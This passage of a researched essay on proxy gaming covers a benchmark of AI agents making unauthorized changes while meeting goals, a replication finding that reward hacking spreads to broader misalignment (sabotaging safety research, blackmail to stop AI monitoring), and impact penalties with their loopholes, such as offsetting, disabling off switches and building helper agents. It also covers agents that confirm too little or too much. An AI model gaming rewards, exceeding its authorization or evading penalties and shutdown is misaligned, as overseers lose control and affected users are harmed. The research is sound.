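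Eleven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorized changes in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included unauthorized changes. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes affected someone outside the organization, such as by emailing a customer.

The 12.8% includes 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous, as when a user asks the agent to forward an email and two emails fit the description. The agent should ask which one the user means, so these tasks have no goal to reach, and the scoring program counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. The published rates imply that these tasks account for about three quarters of the "successful" runs with side effects. In the other 156 tasks, which do have a goal, 4.1% of successful runs had unauthorized changes.

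People don't fully agree on what a request authorizes, either. Three reviewers examined a sample of the changes that the program had assessed. They reached no clear majority on some changes, but where they did, their judgment matched the program's assessment in 72 of 78 cases. A stricter definition of harm that counts only changes visible outside the organization halves the overall rate to 7.6%.

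The differences between models are harder to dismiss, and success rates don't always show them. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal almost equally often, in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

This need not involve gaming, since an agent gains nothing by cancelling the extra meetings. But if a developer trained an agent on such tasks and rewarded only success, a run that cancels one meeting and a run that cancels the whole series would have the same advantage in GRPO, and training would reinforce both equally. On 115 of the tasks, the researchers instructed three models to ask for confirmation first. Unauthorized changes fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of goals met also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points.

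### Does learned gaming spread to other behaviour?

A model that learns to list expected answers may have learned only a trick for passing tests. More worryingly, it may become less trustworthy in general. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that the models could game. As Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*, the models that learned to game the tests also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety research. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broadly harmful behaviour "emergent misalignment".

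Jose and Stastny tested the claim independently on Llama-3.3-70B, which anyone can download. They took 103 coding problems and made the tests incorrect, so that a correct program would fail. The instructions hinted that a program could still pass by quitting before the tests ran or by listing the expected answers. As a control, they trained other copies of the model in a version of the environment that blocked both methods.

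They then looked for bad behaviour unrelated to coding. In one scenario, the model works as an assistant at a trading firm and learns that its role will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has the chance to fabricate a violation. In another, it has material it could use for blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for monitoring AI models. An automated auditor added eight more scores, based on a wide range of conversations. Misalignment rose as models learned to game the tests, but not in models that never learned to do so.

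During training, Jose and Stastny told some models that passing the tests was the only goal and that gaming them was acceptable in this case. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also used this technique, called inoculation prompting. These models gamed the tests too, but scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never gamed anything. Models that gamed the tests without this instruction earned the same kind of reward for the same kind of trick, so the reward alone can't explain why they scored higher on misalignment. The meaning of the trick in context seems to matter. One plausible explanation is that models learn from ordinary human writing to associate cheating with bad character, and that training them to cheat strengthens the rest of that character too.

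Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this association by training the model, before reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 invented documents that described gaming as a helpful way to expose faulty tests. The model came to speak well of gaming and defended that view in debate. Yet once it had learned to game the tests, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its four training runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the probability of such a complete separation would be 1 in 126, the lowest possible with so few runs.

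Invented documents could create a new association, however. One model was trained on a different set, which linked gaming with a preference for judging actions by their consequences. After it learned to game the tests, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Learning to game had no such effect on a model not trained on those documents. This fits the idea that earlier associations determine what else changes when a model learns to game tests, and that old associations are hard to remove.

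The evidence is limited. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks, told the model how to cheat, and trained it until it cheated nearly every time. The scenarios were artificial, and another AI model judged the results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a separate replication and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models they tested. It is unclear why the two replications differ.

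Roth and colleagues found that a finished model's behaviour with one kind of exploit did not predict its behaviour with another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sessions, more than any other model, but opened the file with the solution in only 10%. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the solution file in 56%, and never tampered with what its opponent read. These results also count against the simplest version of the suggestion in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a model which learns to game one measure may acquire a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. If such a strategy fully explained gaming, models that game one kind of task should tend to game others.

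## What happens when an AI system is penalised for large effects?

A developer can't list every kind of damage that an AI agent might do while pursuing its goal. An agent that has to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase, and its reward doesn't include a penalty for that. One proposal is to penalise the agent for any change it makes. Small effects are then treated as a sign of harmlessness, just as few complaints were treated as a sign of sound repairs.

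Such a charge is an impact penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract it from the task reward at every step:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \lambda\, d(s_t; s'_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state of the world, $s'_t$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distance is penalised.

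The penalty is subtracted from the agent's reward, so the agent can still make changes that its task requires if they are worth more than the penalty. Suppose that breaking something carries a penalty of 0.5. Walking through the vase to save time worth 0.1 would lower the agent's total reward, but breaking eggs for an omelette worth 1 would raise it. A rule against all irreversible changes would have prevented the agent from making the omelette.

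*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives another reason for the penalty. Developers often get a reward wrong and correct it once they see what the agent does. They can redirect a factory robot that drives to the wrong place, but doing so won't repair the equipment it has already smashed.

### What counts as an effect?

One way to measure distance is to ask how easily the agent could get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

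$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under the plan $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the best plan takes three steps, reachability is 0.73. If no plan ever gets there, it is 0. When $\gamma$ is exactly 1, speed doesn't matter, and $R$ is just the probability of ever arriving.

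The unreachability measure, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. Breaking a hundred vases therefore brings the same penalty as breaking one, so after the first breakage the penalty no longer discourages the agent from breaking the rest.

Relative reachability fixes this by considering every state instead of only the baseline:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left\{0,\ R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i)\right\}$$

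Here $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are all the possible states. This definition treats an effect as a loss of options, measured as the average amount by which states have become harder to reach than they would have been from the baseline.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either whole or broken, which makes eight combinations. While all three are whole, the agent can bring about any of the eight. After one breakage it can reach only four, after two breakages two, and after three one. With $\gamma = 1$, relative reachability therefore gives distances of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while unreachability gives 1 each time.

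The increases are very uneven, though. Each breakage halves the options that remain, so in a room with a hundred vases the first breakage would account for half of the largest possible distance, and the last fifty together for almost nothing. This happens because every combination has the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that people could give more weight to the states they care about.

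Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward of that kind that the agent could collect if it took action $a$ now and then pursued only that goal. With $\varnothing$ for the action of doing nothing, the agent's reward is

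$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals. If it does nothing, it could still collect 10 from one and 6 from the other, a total of 16. If it opens a crate, it could collect 8 and 9 instead. The changes are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the penalty is $0.67 \times 5/16$, or about 0.21.

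The auxiliary goals can be random because a system's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, spilled paint makes every goal that needs a clean floor harder to achieve, and probably also the goal that the designers should have specified.

Attainable utility preservation counts any change in what the agent could achieve as an effect, including a gain. Penalising gains matters when, for example, the operators are about to switch the agent off. An agent that is off can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch leaves it able to achieve more than doing nothing would. Attainable utility preservation penalises this gain heavily, while a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalise it at all. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

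Empowerment, which appeared earlier as an exploration bonus, measures how much influence the agent has but not what it can influence. It is therefore an unreliable measure of lost options, even if it seems simpler. If the agent destroys one thing and gains equal control over another, its empowerment doesn't change, so a penalty on lost empowerment would be zero despite the damage.

### Compared with what?

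The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works well when nothing else changes the world, but otherwise the agent is also held responsible for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes it, and receives a penalty. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which they call interference.

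It seems better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The agent then isn't penalised when the customer eats the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. This inaction baseline is much closer to what people mean by an effect, but it fails when the agent's task is to prevent something.

Suppose the belt carries a vase instead, which in the baseline falls off the end and breaks. The agent earns a reward of 1 for taking it off the belt. Suppose also that the distance between a world with a whole vase and one with a broken vase is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.2, and ten steps remain. If the agent keeps the vase off the belt, it is penalised 0.2 at every step, or 2 in total, and finishes with −1. If it puts the vase back straight after collecting the reward, it avoids that penalty and keeps nearly all of the 1. The best plan is therefore to save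 the vase and then let it break, which is called offsetting.

Lowering $\lambda$ doesn't help much. At 0.05, the penalty for leaving the vase safe is 0.5 and the rescue becomes worthwhile, but the agent still does better by putting the vase back. The penalty applies because saving the vase is itself a large effect. The baseline is correct, since the vase would otherwise have broken, unlike the baseline of a forest project that overstates the danger to its trees.

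Some measures avoid the problem. Relative reachability with $\gamma = 1$ counts only options that are permanently lost, and an agent that has an intact vase can still break it later, so it has lost no options. With a discount ($\gamma < 1$), the measure penalises the agent again, because states with a broken vase now take longer to reach.

Turner and colleagues' solution is the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step only. The agent loses 0.2 once, when it takes the vase off the belt, and finishes with 0.8. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase whole, so the agent is not penalised for standing still. If the measure also covers what happens after each action, putting the vase back would bring another penalty of 0.2 and no reward.

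### Effects that arrive later

That last condition matters because a step-by-step comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. When it hits the ground, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it, so the breakage counts as part of the baseline and the agent isn't penalised for it.

The penalty can depend heavily on what the agent's action is compared with. Turner and colleagues consider an off switch that ends the run unless the agent disables it within two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. With a discount of 0.996, an agent that disables the switch immediately could get a total discounted reward of 250. An agent that does nothing on the first step could still disable the switch on the next, so the formula gives it 249. Before scaling, the penalty for avoiding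 shutdown is therefore 1, but it would be 250 if the formula compared disabling the switch with actually being off.

The usual fix is an inaction rollout. The agent uses a model of the world to forecast what will happen if it takes the action and then does nothing, and what will happen if it does nothing from the start. It is penalised for the difference between the two forecasts, which includes the vase on the pavement.

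But the agent is penalised when it sets the effect in motion, and the penalty isn't reduced if it then prevents the effect. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, the LessWrong username of Victoria Krakovna, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. Once the door is open, it stays open in the baseline where the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to close it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a version in which wind will come through the open door and knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. If the measure penalises any difference from the baseline, closing the door may even increase the penalty, because the vase breaks in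 the baseline and closing the door saves it.

In another of Vika's examples, an agent drives along a straight road and earns a reward at the end. When it accelerates, it is penalised for a predicted collision with a pedestrian. After that, doing nothing means continuing through a red light, so the agent gets no further penalty for hitting the pedestrian but would probably get one for braking. An agent that compared the world with one in which it had never set off would have a reason to stop.

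Offsetting is therefore harmful when it undoes the purpose of the task and useful when it undoes a by-product. The stepwise baseline removes both kinds. Vika instead proposes returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent at every step while the vase is whole. If that reward is 1 per step and the penalty is 0.2, the agent would lose more by putting the vase back than it would save in penalties.

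Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh other side effects of the finished task. Many tasks also have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a new reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved.

All of these baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. If doing nothing would be bad enough, almost any behaviour looks harmless by comparison. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving such a car would not be penalised for spilling coffee inside it, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash.

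### Getting around the penalty

Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve, so an effect that the agent produces through another machine may go unpenalised. Stuart Armstrong works through an example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot in a gridworld earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button, but its penalty depends on how quickly it could press a red button itself.

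Suppose the value of being $n$ steps from the red button is $0.9^n$. The robot's only route to the blue button starts and ends eight steps from the red button and passes right beside it. The value rises from 0.43 to 0.90 as the robot approaches the red button, then falls back to 0.43 as it moves away. With a stepwise baseline, the penalty for the walk is 0.94, leaving out $\lambda$ and the scaling.

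Now suppose the robot can build a helper from parts within its reach. It programs the helper not to interfere if the robot ever heads for the red button, and otherwise to go to the blue button by any route. Building the helper doesn't change how soon the robot could press the red button, so it incurs no penalty. The robot then stands still forever. The penalty compares the robot's action with doing nothing, so it stays at zero whatever the helper does.

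The robot escapes the penalty only by giving up control of the helper, which keeps working towards the robot's goal. If the robot could still order the helper to the red button, the helper's position would count towards the robot's own abilities, and the penalty would return.

Inaction rollouts narrow this loophole. They forecast what happens if the robot does nothing, and the robot does in fact do nothing, so the helper can't behave one way in the forecast and another in reality. The helper then has to avoid changing the robot's abilities, but it can still do things that the robot would have been penalised for doing.

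The agent can also exploit the penalty without a helper, by limiting its own options, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. Suppose the robot permanently disables its ability to turn before walking the same route. It can no longer reach the red button, so it receives a single penalty of 0.43 for the lost ability. It then walks straight past the button with no further penalty, since being near a button it can't press gives it no additional ability. The total penalty falls from 0.94 to 0.43 for the same walk.

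Penalties on lost abilities are harder to evade with a helper. If the helper needs the robot's legs, the robot loses the ability to reach anything and incurs the penalty. Armstrong therefore thinks that helpers undermine attainable utility preservation much more than they undermine relative reachability. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that an agent might instead persuade a person to act for it. They add that a powerful enough agent can make drastic changes while keeping all its own options open, so relative reachability is vulnerable too.

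One commenter on Armstrong's post compared the problem to deciding whether parents are responsible when their child breaks a vase, which depends on the child's age and many other facts that no compact formula contains. Another replied that responsibility is a distraction and that simple measures already work in complex environments. Armstrong's examples prove that the penalty permits these plans, but because he designed the examples by hand, they are no evidence that a training run would find such plans.

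### The early gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in the sushi and vase worlds and in a third world, where a box blocks the agent's way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, but a slightly longer route leaves it movable. They scored each agent so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

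Without any penalty, the agent scored 0 in the box world. The unreachability penalty didn't raise this score with any baseline, because the agent can't restore the original arrangement whichever way it pushes the box. Relative reachability and a version of attainable utility both came close to 1. In the sushi and vase worlds, the agent already scored 0.8 and 0.98 without a penalty, and the wrong penalty made it do worse. With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 for the sushi, and with the inaction baseline and a discount, relative reachability scored 0 for the vase. Both measures did well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline.

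Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds. Each agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 if it caused a particular side effect, but it never saw this score. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Keeps a crate movable | Doesn't bump into a person | Accepts being switched off | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
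| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility preservation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| – with starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| – with inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| – charging only for losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but the version tested used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Each of those choices caused the corresponding failure in attainable utility preservation. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five if it used their design choices instead. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about baselines than about whether to count states or goals.

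The most surprising result is that random auxiliary goals worked, and as few as five were enough. If abilities were unrelated, a designer would need a huge number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate.

Other conditions were favourable too. The agents that passed all five tests planned with a perfect model of their world. A version that learned without such a model disabled the off switch, because it couldn't forecast delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues also gave their agents perfect knowledge of what would happen if they did nothing. For each penalty they tried eight values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. This is a reasonable way to compare penalties at their best, but a developer who had such a score could train on it and wouldn't need a penalty.

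Choosing $\lambda$ without the score is difficult. In Turner and colleagues' worlds, reaching the goal ended the run and the agent lost every ability, so the penalty was exactly $\lambda$ and the net reward was $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished. They suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be too narrow for this method. Suppose only values between 0.62 and 0.68 are both safe and useful. A designer who starts at 1 and lowers $\lambda$ by 0.1 each time will go from 0.7, where the agent does nothing, to 0.6, where it does damage. Naiff and Goel add that the designer may not notice the damage, since some long-term effects may be known to the agent but not to people.

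### Do language-model agents recognize irreversible actions?

Agents built on language models act mostly by calling tools, such as a function that deletes a calendar entry. Nobody can list all the states such an agent might reach, so recent work focuses on the narrower question of whether anyone can undo a given call.

*POLAR* (2026) grades the answer. If the relevant weight is 1, a call that another call exactly reverses scores 1. A call that someone can only compensate for, at a loss of 0.3, scores 0.7. A call that uses something up for good, or has effects outside the system, scores 0. These scores serve the same purpose as relative reachability did for the vases, but they come from annotations about each tool instead of a calculation over states. For comparison, *POLAR* includes a simpler check that prompts a model to reply with one word, "reversible" or "irreversible".

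Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested what small models do when they can act. They labelled each tool in a simulated office as one that only reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or makes an irreversible change. They instructed the model to ask the user before any irreversible call. This instruction is closer to Lindner and colleagues' suggestion, that a large predicted impact should prompt a question to the designer, than to a penalty that the agent can outweigh with reward.

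Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. It asked before two thirds of its deletions but rarely before sending an email. It seems to have treated deleting something as irreversible more readily than sending a message that people then read. It could also be too cautious. When users asked it to cancel an event and said there was no need to check with them, it succeeded only 32% of the time.

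Training on examples of correct behaviour eliminated unconfirmed calls on the same kinds of office task. But in an online shop with unfamiliar tools, the untrained model made 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks, while two trained versions made 37 and 24. All the versions trained only on such examples were also worse at buying an item than the untrained model. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had learned to ask for confirmation based on the names of particular tools rather than on whether an action was irreversible.

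They tried to correct this by writing the labels into the tools' descriptions and renaming some tools during training. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which could be chance. Training the model on pairs of good and bad actions reduced them to 5, compared with 24 for a control, but the share of tasks completed fell from 84% to 67%. Raising $\lambda$ has much the same effect.

Three other small models made 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed calls in the shop before training and 45, 6 and 39 after it. The low numbers before training are weak evidence of caution, at least for Phi-4-mini, which hardly called any tools. Larger models seem to have difficulties too. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study in which frontier agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. Moving a meeting to Tuesday twice is harmless,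 but repeating a payment can send the money twice.

The labels depend on human judgement. The agent could delete a sent email from the mailbox, but Kovalenko and Redchych count it as irreversible because the recipients have read it. Labels of this kind already exist in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, but only as advisory hints. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a survey of 98,291 registered tools, which found that such labels are common but too coarse to identify what a call does. People likewise had to specify what the user had allowed for each task in SABench, the test of unauthorized changes.

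### Can size stand in for harm?

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna defends impact penalties by arguing that many of the catastrophes people fear from advanced AI are side effects. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine built to make paperclips converts the whole planet into them. A penalty on large effects might prevent this even if nobody has managed to specify what people value, because turning the planet into paperclips rules out nearly every other possible future.

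In a discussion below Vika's post, Turner distinguished between using an impact penalty to stop a very capable system from gaining catastrophic amounts of power and using one to prevent particular harms, such as running over cats. He thought that if a clean solution to the problem of power exists, it won't need detailed knowledge of what objects mean to people. He conceded that preventing particular harms would require that knowledge, since whether ten cats matter more than two pigeons depends on someone's values.

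Lindner and colleagues show that a larger effect can be less harmful, using the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised according to the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one process releases 10 kilograms of poison and another releases 100 kilograms of oxygen for the same output. The penalty is smaller for the poison, so the system prefers that process. Raising $\lambda$ far enough makes the system close the plant, and lowering it never makes the oxygen process preferable. The same penalty would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

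This is a property gap in the reverse direction. The system has correctly recorded both the waste and what would have happened without the plant, but small effects here aren't evidence that a process is harmless. Attainable utility could distinguish the two processes if the auxiliary goals included clean water, but somebody would then have to choose the goals with harm in mind, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

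Naiff and Goel take a larger example from Armstrong that counts against the argument about catastrophes. In it, an AI system calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that over a billion years this will shift the orbits of the planets. If effects are measured by the mass that moves, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. A measure based on options would avoid this mistake, but Turner pointed out that it would miss the loss of a vase on the other side of the planet, because that loss would never appear in calculations of what the agent itself can achieve.

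Krakovna accepts much of the criticism. In the interview she says that an impact measure that is both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible. She still sees an advantage in a separate impact term, even one that incorporates human preferences, because people could inspect it more easily than a single reward that covers everything.

Naiff and Goel give another reason to think impact is easier to specify than value. People who disagree completely about whether an act is good may still agree that its effects are large, as Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed about the invasion of Poland. When people disagree about that too, a designer can count an act as large if anyone considers it large. The agent would then leave some useful things undone, but it wouldn't need to settle whose values are right. This argument seems sound for invasions but less convincing for the chemical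 plant. Even if everyone agreed on the mass of the waste, the designer would still need to know which waste is poisonous.

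## What makes a criterion based on effects harder to game?

A charity that relies on its complaint score can still change what the crews know about the score, how much money depends on it, and what else the charity checks. Each change discourages some kinds of gaming but does little to prevent others.

### Hiding the measure

A crew can't aim at a measure it doesn't know. Similarly, pupils who know the subject of a school exam but not its questions prepare best by learning the subject. Manheim points out that the goal must be clear for this to work, because pupils who didn't know which subject the exam covered would have no reason to study anything in particular. Crews who know that the charity wants sound pumps, but not that it counts complaints, have a reason to repair pumps well and no special reason to visit the clerk.

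Schools also write new questions every year, because people can work out a secret measure from its results. Suppose the crews think the office could be using any of eight measures, and each year's bonuses let them rule out half of the remaining ones. After three years they know which one it is. They may find out sooner if someone in the office tells them, and a manager whose own job depends on good results has a motive to do so. Secrecy also doesn't stop a habit like greasing handles from spreading through rehiring.

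Many people would object that a crew deserves to know the rule that decides its pay. A crew can't contest or learn from a score it has never seen. The law sometimes requires openness too, and Manheim thinks public authorities should meet a higher standard of fairness than private firms. He recommends secret measures mainly when they will be used only once, or when the judge wants to measure people without motivating them.

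The charity could instead choose the measure after the crews have finished. If one district's log looks suspiciously empty, the office can use another measure there instead of complaints, and a crew that expects this has less reason to bribe the clerk. But the office could also ignore complaints because its favourite crew did badly on them. Manheim suggests giving the decision to an outsider and publishing the full list of measures in advance, so that the outsider can only drop measures or change their weights. The crews still have to wait longer to find out how they did.

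Choosing the measure by lottery removes the favouritism. Suppose the charity announces four measures: complaints, water flow, a water sample and a survey of households. After each repair it draws one at random and pays the crew 100 dollars if the pump does well on it. A crew that has done a sound repair earns the money whichever measure is drawn. A crew that has done a bad repair and bribed the clerk earns it one time in four, or 25 dollars on average, which is less than a bribe of 30 dollars. Paying 25 dollars for each measure the pump does well on would deter the bribe equally well, but the charity would have to collect all four measures for every pump.

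The lottery fails if one trick works on every measure. As Manheim notes, testing pupils on more subjects doesn't help if they are cheating on the tests. Under the lottery, two crews can also do identical imperfect work and receive different pay. Manheim supports these methods with arguments and examples, not trials, so it isn't clear how much gaming they would prevent.

### Giving the score less weight

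Fairness is less of a problem if the charity publishes the rule and lets less money depend on it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) shows that a judge who expects manipulation should give the data less weight than even a good forecast would.

A simple version of their model shows why. Let $V$ be the soundness of a crew's repairs, with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the charity wants to pay each crew an amount that matches $V$. It pays $w$ for each point of the score. Crews differ in their talent for gaming, $G$, which has nothing to do with soundness and has a standard deviation of 2. We can measure $G$ from its average, since the charity can subtract the average amount of gaming from everybody's score. Crews game more when points are worth more, so the score is

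$$S = V + wG$$

and the average squared error of the payment $wS$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(wS - V)^2\right] = (1-w)^2 + 4w^4$$

| How the charity chooses $w$ | $w$ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| From old records, when nobody gamed | 1 | 4.00 |
| The best forecast from the scores that this weight produces | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The lowest possible error | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Ignoring the score | 0 | 1.00 |

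A charity that trusts its old records does four times worse than one that ignores them. At a weight of 0.5, half of the variation in scores comes from soundness and half from gaming, so 0.5 is also the correct weight for a forecast. A charity that kept updating its forecast would therefore have no reason to change the weight. But it would do better with a slightly smaller weight, because the forecast would be only a little worse for any given set of scores, and the crews would respond by gaming less, which would make the scores a better guide to soundness.

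A weight of 0.42 is hard to keep to. Once the crews have adjusted to it, they game their scores less, and a weight of 0.59 would give the best forecast from those scores. A crew that expects the office to raise the weight will game its scores accordingly. The charity therefore has to commit to leaving some good information unused, which may be hard to explain to a donor.

The model also assumes that the bonus has no good effects. But where care makes quiet logs easier to obtain, a smaller bonus also reduces care.

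A cap lowers the weight only for high scores. Manheim's example is a bonus for sales staff who reach a fixed target, which gives them less reason to harass customers than a commission on every sale. Capping also helps when the errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example with the faulty phone lines, the repairs with the highest scores had an average soundness of 0. If the charity treats all repairs that score above 2 as equally good and picks one at random, the average soundness is 1.64.

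The same cap would be a mistake if the extreme scores reflected real value. When one repair in a hundred was worth 100 because other villages could copy it, picking the highest scores always found those repairs. Picking at random among scores above 2 gave an average value of only about 31.

A cap does not reduce the incentive to game for a crew just below the target. Limits can also lead people to approach them who would otherwise have stayed far away. Manheim cites Steven Shorrock, who observed of the maximum working hours for airline crews that a limit on something related to efficiency tends to become a target.

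### Sending an engineer to some of the pumps

The charity can't afford to send an engineer to every village, but visiting a random sample can be enough to make gaming unprofitable. Let $p$ be the probability of a visit, $L$ the penalty if the engineer finds an unsound repair, and $g$ what the crew gains by gaming. On average, gaming doesn't pay if

$$pL > g$$

Suppose again that a careful repair costs a crew 60 dollars more than a careless one, and that three quiet months cost 30 dollars in bribes. The crew then gains 30 dollars by gaming the criterion. If the charity can hold back 200 dollars of the crew's pay, it needs to visit more than 15% of the pumps to make gaming unprofitable. At 100 dollars a visit, that costs about 15 dollars per repair, compared with 100 dollars if it visited every pump. A penalty of 1,000 dollars would reduce the necessary share to 3%, though few village crews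 could pay it.

The calculation changes if the crew can mislead the engineer. Let $d$ be the share of unsound repairs that the engineer detects and $f$ the share of sound ones that they fail by mistake. A crew that works carefully can now be punished too, so only the difference between the two deters gaming:

$$p\,(d - f)\,L > g$$

If crews seal their wellheads so that the engineer detects 60% of unsound repairs, and the engineer wrongly fails 10% of sound ones, the charity has to visit more than 30% of the pumps to make gaming unprofitable. At that rate, an honest crew loses an average of 6 dollars per repair to the engineer's mistakes. If the engineer detects only 25% of unsound repairs, even visiting every pump would only cancel the gain from gaming.

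Bribery is harder to fix with a larger penalty. If the engineer will pass any pump for 50 dollars, a crew can pay that instead of the official penalty, whether the penalty is 200 or 1,000 dollars. The charity would have to visit more than 60% of the pumps, or find another engineer.

This arithmetic assumes that crews know the odds and care only about average gains, and it isn't evidence of how real crews behave. But random visits are useful even if they deter nobody, because they show how closely the score tracks soundness. Visiting only pumps with bad scores wouldn't show this, because the charity would miss the unsound pumps with good scores. The engineer's judgement is a much closer proxy than the score, but it is still a proxy, because nobody can see in one afternoon whether a pump will give safe water for years.

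### Measuring what the score leaves out

If inspections keep finding the same problem, the charity can add it to the score. Manheim gives the example of schools judged half on reading and half on arithmetic, which in effect gives science, art and physical education a weight of zero. Even a rough measure, such as hours spent in art classes, reduces the pressure to cut those classes completely.

In the earlier example of flow and cleanliness, even a badly chosen weight recovers most of the lost utility. With a limited budget ($2^x + 2^y \le 20$), maximizing the flow $x$ alone gave a true utility of 4.25, while the best possible was 6.64. Suppose the charity adds a measure of cleanliness, $y$, but gives it only a quarter of the weight it should have. Maximizing $x + y/4$ leads to $x = 4$ and $y = 2$, for a true utility of 6, which recovers nearly three quarters of the loss.

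This works because the charity measures cleanliness correctly. Crews might find a way to game that measure too, so someone has to look for it. Each addition also makes it harder for crews to tell what the charity wants.

### Staying where the proxy was reliable

Someone must notice what a score leaves out before they can add it. AI researchers have also studied keeping a system close to the behaviour for which the proxy was known to work, which doesn't require anyone to notice what is missing.

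In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start with a base policy, which is an existing way of choosing actions, such as ordinary human driving. They call a reward an $r$-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy does.

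In one simulation, a designer wants shorter journeys and controls a few self-driving cars that can influence the traffic around them. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally, because they hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely. But cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the slip roads, which kept the motorway fast and left everyone on the slip roads waiting.

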